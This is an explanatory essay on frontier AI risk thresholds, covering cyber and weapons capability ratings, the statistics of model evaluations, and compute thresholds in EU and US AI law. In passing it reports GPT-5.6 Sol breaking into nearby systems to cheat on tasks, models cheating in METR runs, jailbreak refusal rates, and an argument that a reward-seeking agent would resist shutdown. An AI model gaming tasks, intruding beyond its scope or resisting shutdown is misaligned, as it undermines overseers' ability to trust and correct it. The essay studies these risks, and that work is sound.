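In the first week of August 2026, OpenAI's tests of the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra showed large advances in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the model. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

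OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Constantin, the new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. Acting this early is expensive if the model turns out to be below the threshold. But if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept developing a Critical model with weaker protections.

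The company then gathered more evidence, which it described on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is particularly good evidence because a model can't have memorized how to exploit unknown flaws.

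Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account complete control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

These results show a very high level of skill, but they don't exactly match the wording of the threshold. The definition requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems "without human intervention", while OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system, in tests led by experts. The company's September 1 summary was slightly looser, saying that the model didn't need a person to guide each step. A stricter reader might have waited for more examples, but OpenAI had good reason to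 interpret its rule broadly, because wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold could do much more harm than wrongly concluding that it has crossed it.

Later results make the broad reading look sensible. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released this more specialized model to a few vetted customers on November 5. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber is a different model from Astra, so these results don't confirm Astra's rating, but they suggest that OpenAI was right to expect this kind of ability to extend to many flaws.

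OpenAI's framework allowed Astra's release despite its Critical rating because OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on September 3. The company limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and watches accounts for signs of abuse.

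To check whether Astra might attack without being asked, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result from OpenAI's own test is encouraging, but the company also relies on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, and it had reported that Astra was harder to monitor.

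### Claude Opus 5.5 and weapons expertise

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a known kind of weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The decisions on Opus 5.5 and Astra concern different kinds of harm, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that Opus 5.5 could have crossed, so the finding doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is less dangerous than Astra overall.

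OpenAI could show that Astra was Critical by pointing to attacks that worked, but Anthropic had to argue that Opus 5.5 couldn't do something to show that it was below CB-2. The strength of that argument depends on how well Anthropic elicited the model's capabilities. Anthropic also couldn't run the most direct test, which was to give a well-funded team the model and see whether they could develop a new weapon. It could test parts of the work, but even if the model could do each part separately, a team might not be able to put them together, and if the model failed one part, the team might find help with it elsewhere.

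Anthropic had already faced this difficulty with AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, though a strict reading of its policy required one only for a model that had crossed the threshold. When OpenAI responded to Astra in August, it also took some of the precautions meant for a higher level while it was still unsure.

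### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps is to give people a practical task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Hong and colleagues did this in the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with mid-2025 models or with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks used skills also useful for producing a virus.

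Of the 77 people who had the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, one or two people could have changed which group did better. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to about 6 points better, which is compatible with the models nearly doubling the success rate or making it much lower.

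The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on such a difficult sequence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. They found some hint of a benefit when they combined the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they had not planned this analysis before the trial, and the interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

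A small benefit on each task could still matter over a whole project. If a project required three independent tasks and a model made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.7 times (1.4³) as likely. The trial can't show whether this happens.

The trial gives some evidence against a very large effect. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory sequence by 4.7, as AISI found for writing a protocol, about 19 of the 77 people would have finished it instead of 4. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the trial's counts, is about 0.2 to 3, which excludes 4.7. Help with writing a protocol doesn't seem to have led to equal help with carrying it out, at least for these people and models.

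The trial used models from mid-2025 and measured how much they helped novices under its conditions. It doesn't show how much Claude Opus 5.5 would help, or how much the older models would help an experienced biologist or someone who had practiced using them for months. The trial is more than a year out of date as evidence that a late-2026 model is safe, and citing it as proof of danger would mean ignoring its main result.

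### Uncertainty from chance and scoring

Small samples are a problem for tests of models too, since one run of a long cyberattack can take many hours. If a model succeeds s times in n runs, its observed success rate is p = s/n. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit the result, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Here are some examples:

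| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

When Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack, it succeeded in three of ten runs, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 11% to 60%. This uncertainty hardly matters if the threshold is being able to do the attack at all, because one genuine success is enough to meet it. But if the threshold is a 50% success rate, this result can't show whether the model has met it.

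A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a true success rate above 25%. It would take about 380 failures in a row to bring the top of the confidence interval down to 1%, and even a 1% success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can try thousands of times. Repeating one task also doesn't show how the model would do on a different one, so a developer may learn more from ten runs on each of 20 varied tasks than from 200 runs on one.

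The way a test is scored can create more uncertainty than chance does. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR had previously found that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would take about 19 months to go from the lowest figure to the highest.

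No way of scoring these runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, although the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes raises it, although the model never did the work. Leaving them out gives an estimate in between, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those left out. More runs wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement is about what should count as success. A company that had set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have found GPT-5.6 Sol well below it if these runs counted as failures and well above it by the other two methods.

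## How do laws use training compute to select models for scrutiny?

A legislature has to define which models a law covers, often before anyone has trained them, whereas a company can test its own models directly. The main laws on advanced AI use training compute to do this. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York, so a model between the two can face heavy duties in the EU but none of California's special duties.

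### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks well. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". These include any model with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to establish in advance, the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

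The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

The act allows for the compute threshold being wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, though the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also use a list of other criteria to put a model below the threshold into the stricter group. So the threshold mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument.

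The timing of the notice matters too. At the speed described earlier, Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 of its 67 days, but Meta would have known the planned total before it started. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, therefore suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. They also want the rules to be clearer about how certain a developer has to be that it will cross the threshold. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and their views don't bind the Commission.

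The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without a new law. It hadn't done so when Erben and colleagues reported.

### Higher lines in the United States

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected those models and how the models performed in safety tests. It also set a lower threshold for biological models. This rule only required reporting, so companies could still release models above the threshold. After President Trump revoked the order, no federal compute threshold of this kind remained.

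California then adopted the same number in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, and those with large revenues must also publish a safety framework. Newsom had earlier vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

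Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 exceeds all of these thresholds, while Kimi K2.5, which is about as capable, is below them all.

The European threshold counts floating-point operations, while California's counts "integer or floating-point operations", as the executive order did. California's wording prevents a developer from avoiding the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The difference is minor today but could matter if developers move to simpler number formats to save money.

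### Two ways to count

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. The parameter-based method uses the formula given earlier, C ≈ 6ND, and needs only the number of active parameters and training tokens. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so utilization is usually well below 100%.

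Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia H100 chips. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed in the number format Meta mainly used is about 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have done

1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the estimate is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% above the parameter-based figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

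The two methods disagree partly because the hardware-based method counts every reported chip-hour as if it were productive, while 6ND counts only the operations that the stated amount of training requires. Training on 16,384 chips for 67 days comes to 26.3 million chip-hours, 4.5 million fewer than Meta reports. Some of the extra hours may have gone to restarting after breakdowns, repeating lost work or post-training.

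Both estimates put Llama 3.1 405B on the same side of every legal threshold, so the gap between them makes no difference here. It would matter for a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ by one method and 1.04 × 10²⁵ by the other, because the 10²⁵ threshold lies between those figures. Careless use of the hardware formula can produce much bigger errors. Leaving out utilization, for example, would put Llama 3.1 405B above California's threshold. Chip makers also advertise peak speeds for less precise number formats, or for calculations that skip zeros, and these can be twice the speed that belongs in the formula.

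The developer knows the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) exactly, so it can quickly calculate training compute if the architecture is simple enough for the formula to fit. A company that rented the developer its chips can estimate compute from how many were used and for how long, but it has to guess their utilization, the share of peak performance they achieved. If utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is about 1.7 times the lowest.

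### What counts as training?

It is hard to decide which operations count toward a model's training compute. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble says this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model write text for use in training) and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues think the word "cumulative" needs further clarification.

Suppose that a model with 405 billion parameters has been trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer then has it write a trillion tokens of answers to hard problems, keeps the best 1%, and trains the model on those. Writing takes 2N operations per token and training takes 6N:

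| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.9 trillion | 9.48 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the answers | 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Training on the best 1% | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10²² |

If the developer counts only the two training stages, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. Adding the written answers raises it to 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. One could argue that most of the answers shouldn't count because they were discarded and never used for training, but the developer needed all of them to find the good ones.

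Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the finished model, with specific exclusions, so a developer would have to justify leaving anything out. This is a sensible default, though companies could still argue over whether generating an answer that was later discarded contributed "directly". The problem will probably grow, because reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a program improves by competing against itself, both rely on a model making many attempts and learning from the results.

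Distillation makes it unclear whether a student model's training compute should include its teacher's. In the earlier example, teaching the small student took a tiny fraction of the compute that Meta had spent on the teacher. Counting the teacher's training would put every student of Llama 3.1 405B above the European threshold, however weak the student, but leaving it out could let a strong student stay below it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate provision for distillation, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

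Modified models also complicate the use of compute thresholds. SB 53 adds the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

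Such a large allowance spares thousands of small companies that adapt open-weight models for ordinary uses, but it would miss some of the changes that matter most for safety. For example, an outsider could train an open-weight model to reason, which can add a lot of capability, using far less than a third of the original compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes much less than that.

Frequent updates create another problem for developers who modify their own models. A company that releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps improving it may cross the threshold months later, perhaps with an update that changes very little. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates, particularly at OpenAI, have made it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They had little evidence for their advice on this because DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models that had shared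 detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

### Checking a developer's figure

Erben and colleagues discuss one way to catch a developer that reports a false compute figure, which is to compare the estimate based on tokens and parameters with the one based on chip-hours. Suppose Meta had claimed that it used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours, so the chips would have run at 8% of their peak speed, when a competent developer gets about 40%. An inspector would want to know how the remaining capacity was used. To avoid suspicion, Meta would have had to falsify both the number of tokens or parameters and its data center records.

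Companies that rent out chips could supply those records without seeing the model or its training data. Proposals to involve them are almost as old as the thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites an October 2023 proposal for these companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. The method works less well for developers like Meta that own their chips.

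Undeclared training runs are harder to find, but large ones need a lot of hardware. At the speed Meta achieved, a thousand H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. A regulator could therefore concentrate on large clusters, which is another option in the study. Executive Order 14110 had included such a rule, for clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That speed requires about 100,000 H100s, six times as many as Meta used at once. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

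A large computing cluster shows that someone could be training a frontier model, but the same chips can be used to run models for users. A developer might also split a training run across several sites. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest protecting whistleblowers, since a secret run would need engineers who know about it.

### The case for compute, and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter, even if it isn't a precise measure of danger. It is available early, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it, not on university laboratories.

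Erben and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and say that other metrics do worse overall. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. Her main reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and keeps changing. She cited Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

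Llama 3 8B, the better model, used less training compute than Falcon 180B even though it was trained on far more data. By the 6ND formula, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon 180B's roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴.

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that falls below it. The usual defence of thresholds, that they only select models for testing, which should then show which ones are weak, doesn't address this problem. Techopedia's *California's SB 53* quotes the lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian raising the problem with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek built R1 from a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

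Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that R1 was not the most capable model in the world, and that watching the largest developers still gives a government early warning. This seems right for general models, but early warning is only part of what people expect from a threshold. Watching only the largest models can show when a new danger first appears without covering every model that has it.

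Hooker also made the reasonable objection that governments had never justified their particular numbers. No known change at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP makes a model dangerous, and the earlier evidence on emergence gives no reason to expect abilities as different as hacking and virology to appear at the same amount of compute. Many legal limits are arbitrary in this sense and still useful, such as a speed limit of 50 when nothing special happens at 51. But lawmakers should still have a reason for choosing 50 over 500, and the American and European compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

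Hooker also objects that compute spent after training can improve a model without adding to its training total, and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Erben and colleagues concede both points. They write that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, which they attribute to longer reasoning, synthetic data and self-play, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Hooker wanted thresholds that adjust automatically, for example by covering a certain percentage of each year's models. Heim and Koessler also expected governments to update their thresholds, so the two sides are closer on this than the tone of the debate suggests.

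### Up or down?

People who agree that a compute threshold should change over time can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given ability, so a threshold meant to catch every model with that ability has to fall. But the largest training runs keep growing, and more companies can afford a run of any given size, so if a regulator has only enough staff to examine a dozen or so models properly, its threshold has to rise.

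Take the earlier estimates, in which efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold a year, and start both thresholds at 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Years later | Line that follows a fixed ability | Line that follows the largest runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3,375 |

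After two years, a threshold that tracks the compute needed for the ability is already below what DeepSeek used for R1, and one that tracks the compute used by frontier models is above both the European and Californian thresholds. A regulator that chose a threshold between the two would miss many models with the ability and still have too many to examine.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and consider it increasingly difficult to use compute to track a specific level of capability. They also propose regular reviews of the threshold, with ongoing assessment by regulators and groups of experts.

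The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. For a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year, about the number Erben and colleagues want.

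A relative line, however, can exempt models that are no safer than before. If one company trains a model with ten times as much compute as anyone before it, the line rises tenfold, and models that used to need scrutiny no longer do. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the line would be at 5 × 10²⁵, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. A government could keep the old duties for models already covered, but new models just like them would be exempt. Setting a relative line also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies now tend to keep secret.

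Laws also differ in who can change the threshold. In Europe, the Commission can. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change SB 53's definitions, but the legislature decides. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make change harder still. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

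Requiring a vote to change the compute threshold protects companies from a regulator that keeps extending its own reach, but it also means the threshold will likely be years out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that letting a regulator update the criteria would fully solve this, since it may find updating them difficult too. They would rather regulate the large companies that build the models.

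### The American fight over 10²⁵

Congress now faces the same disagreement and has not passed a federal law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators.

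Anthropic had earlier supported SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says the scope of its own proposal reflects its current understanding of how much training compute a potentially dangerous model needs. It expects that amount to fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Under the proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

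By October, Anthropic was showing a draft bill to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) includes a similar statement from an Anthropic spokesperson.

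David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold almost immediately. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of an October 17 post in which he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

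On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a letter asking for federal rules in five areas of AI safety (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Sacks replied the same day, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, and that compliance costs would hurt smaller companies and independent developers most, giving rich companies like Anthropic an advantage.

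Sacks's figure for the leading models is plausible, though most companies don't publish how much compute they use. He is also right that a company no longer has to be a giant to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. At Meta's speed per chip, that takes about 7 million chip-hours. If chips rented for $2 an hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise.

But under Anthropic's framework, a startup that exceeded the compute threshold with a $14 million training run would still be exempt unless it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. The objection is therefore weak as a description of who would have to comply at first, but stronger as a prediction, because a successful startup could reach those amounts within a few years while its models remained far behind the best. The objection would be much stronger against the draft bill if the bill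 had loosened the revenue and budget requirements, but published accounts of the bill don't make clear whether it did.

Sacks and Anthropic are also answering different questions. Sacks is asking where the frontier is, which makes 10²⁵ too low. Erben and colleagues' goal of 10 to 20 models similarly implies a threshold that rises over time. Anthropic is asking how much compute a dangerous model needs, and even 10²⁵ may be too high for that purpose, given what Chinese open-weight models have done with less.

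Other critics of the draft think it is too weak, but they are mostly talking about a separate threshold, based on risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that the government could have a model blocked only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage exceeding $1 billion. The compute threshold would instead determine which developers have to test their models. Thezvi complains that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the risk threshold. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help with that, because OpenAI is well above every level proposed.

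The draft would also override some state laws, including rules in California, according to CNA, so Congress could replace a 10²⁶ threshold with a different one. An earlier House draft, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would likewise have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June.

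The two representatives later wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers stronger than Anthropic's draft. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help her, but the new members don't take their seats until January.

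## What could select models better than training compute alone?

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission consider factors other than training compute, and critics of compute thresholds have proposed several other ways to choose models for closer scrutiny. Some rules measure what a model can do, while others measure how many people use it, how independently it acts or how much money its developer has. Rules that measure danger more directly usually can't be applied until later.

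| What the rule measures | When the answer is available | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small, efficient or specialized models | Large models with weak abilities |
| Scores on standard tests | Once there is a model to test | Models whose dangerous skills the tests don't cover | Models that are good at everything except causing harm |
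| Number of users | After release | Models that only a few people use | Popular models with modest abilities |
| Change in a modified model's behavior | After the modification | Models that change in ways the tests don't cover | Models with a new style or language |
| Length of time a system acts without approval | When someone sets up the system | Models that only give advice | Simple automation |
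| Training to pursue distant goals | Before training | Models that help a criminal without planning anything themselves | Planners that can do only one safe job |
| The developer's revenue and spending | Before training | Models from startups and universities | Weak models from rich companies |

### The Commission's other criteria

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria for deciding whether to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The fourth is the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The fifth covers test results, how autonomous the model is, and what tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach in the European market and its number of registered end users.

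The Commission can use these criteria to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer then has the same duties as one whose model is above the threshold. It can ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months.

This power could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which combined strong reasoning with modest training compute. But the annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries, so a developer below the threshold can't be sure whether the stricter rules will apply. Someone also has to notice a model before it can be designated. If a little-known company released a small model that was very good at hacking, thousands of people might have copies before the scientists sent their alert.

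The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which its guidelines describe as able to produce text, speech, images or video. A model that handles only DNA would therefore probably fall outside the rules, even though the annex mentions biological sequences. The biological-sequence criterion is more likely to matter for a chatbot that can also design proteins.

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies to help put these rules into practice. One, by Erben and colleagues, covered compute. Others covered high-impact capabilities, the reach of models, and modified models.

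### Selecting by test scores

If regulators could measure capabilities cheaply, they would have much less need for compute as a stand-in. Automated tests can do some of this measurement. A regulator could choose a set of questions and tasks, fix the scaffold and the token budget, and require developers to report their models' scores. Ruan and colleagues found that models that do well on one common benchmark usually do well on others, so a general test gives some information about skills it doesn't include.

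A threshold set as a test score stays useful longer than one set as an amount of training compute, because it still applies to models with a given ability after better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce that ability.

The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as those models improve. Like a compute threshold tied to the largest training run, this standard could stop covering models that are no safer than before. A fixed standard would keep covering them, along with a growing number of others.

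Developers could also try to avoid scrutiny by making their models score badly. This would be hard on a well-known test of general ability, because customers use the same scores to choose a model. Developers have no such reason to do well on a private test of hacking or virology, so the regulator would need to run the test itself or send someone to watch. Inflated scores are a less serious problem. A developer that trained a mediocre model on material resembling the test might push it over the threshold, but the developer would then have to pay for the extra testing.

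### Selecting by the number of users

The AI Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test measures a model's reach more than its ability. If one user in a million wanted to use a model for an attack, a model with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a model with 10,000 users would probably have none.

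User numbers become available too late to prevent the first harm, and they can be a poor measure of exposure. A single business customer might use a model only to sort its own mail, or might build it into an app with 50 million users. People who download an open-weight model don't have to register with its developer. A single skilled group with a stolen model could also do more damage than millions of people using a model for everyday tasks.

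Reach is therefore more useful for deciding how closely to watch a model after release than for finding dangerous models beforehand. For example, a regulator could require the developer of a widely used model of moderate ability to file incident reports more often, without requiring a full set of weapons tests.

### When does a modified model count as new?

One of the Joint Research Centre's studies proposes replacing the Commission's one-third compute rule with a test of whether a modified model's behavior has changed enough to treat it as new. This could catch modifications that take little compute but matter for safety, such as removing a model's safeguards.

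To apply such a rule, someone has to test the model before and after the modification and decide how much change is enough. Some large changes in behavior don't matter for safety. For example, training a model to answer every question in Welsh would change almost every word of its answers without making it better at chemistry. A test for dangerous changes would have to measure particular abilities and how often the model refuses harmful requests.

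Small tests make this comparison unreliable. Suppose the original model answers 100 of 200 chemistry questions correctly and the modified version answers 114. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 17 points better, so the modification may have made no difference. With 2,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 4 to 10 points better. Developers can afford an automated test of that length, but not a laboratory trial with thousands of volunteers.

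People modify open-weight models far too often for a regulator to test every version. Under the compute rule, most of these developers can at least see immediately that they have no obligations. A regulator could keep that exemption for ordinary modifications and require a short test when somebody trains a model to reason, adds sensitive biological data or removes safeguards.

### Autonomy and long-term planning

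In a 2025 position paper, Takayuki Osogami argued that regulators should judge AI agents by how autonomously they operate. He worried that compute thresholds miss agents whose abilities come mainly from inference compute. He proposed looking at the sequences of actions an agent takes, since its operator can observe these more easily than all the effects those actions have on the world.

A simple rule might require extra checks for any agent that can take more than 100 actions without a person's approval. The rule would cover even a small model if someone connected it to a computer and let it run overnight. But it would miss a model that explained in one answer how to make a nerve agent. It would also catch many harmless programs, such as one that renames 10,000 photographs, unless it also depended on what the actions could affect.

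The rule would have to apply to people who set up agents as well as people who train models, because the same model can have much more freedom in one scaffold than in another. Human approval can also become a formality. An agent that has to stop after every 100 actions can still take 1,000 if an employee clicks "continue" nine times without reading anything.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focused on a narrower group, which they called long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long period. An example would be a system trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over several years. Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with it, since being switched off would end its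 rewards.

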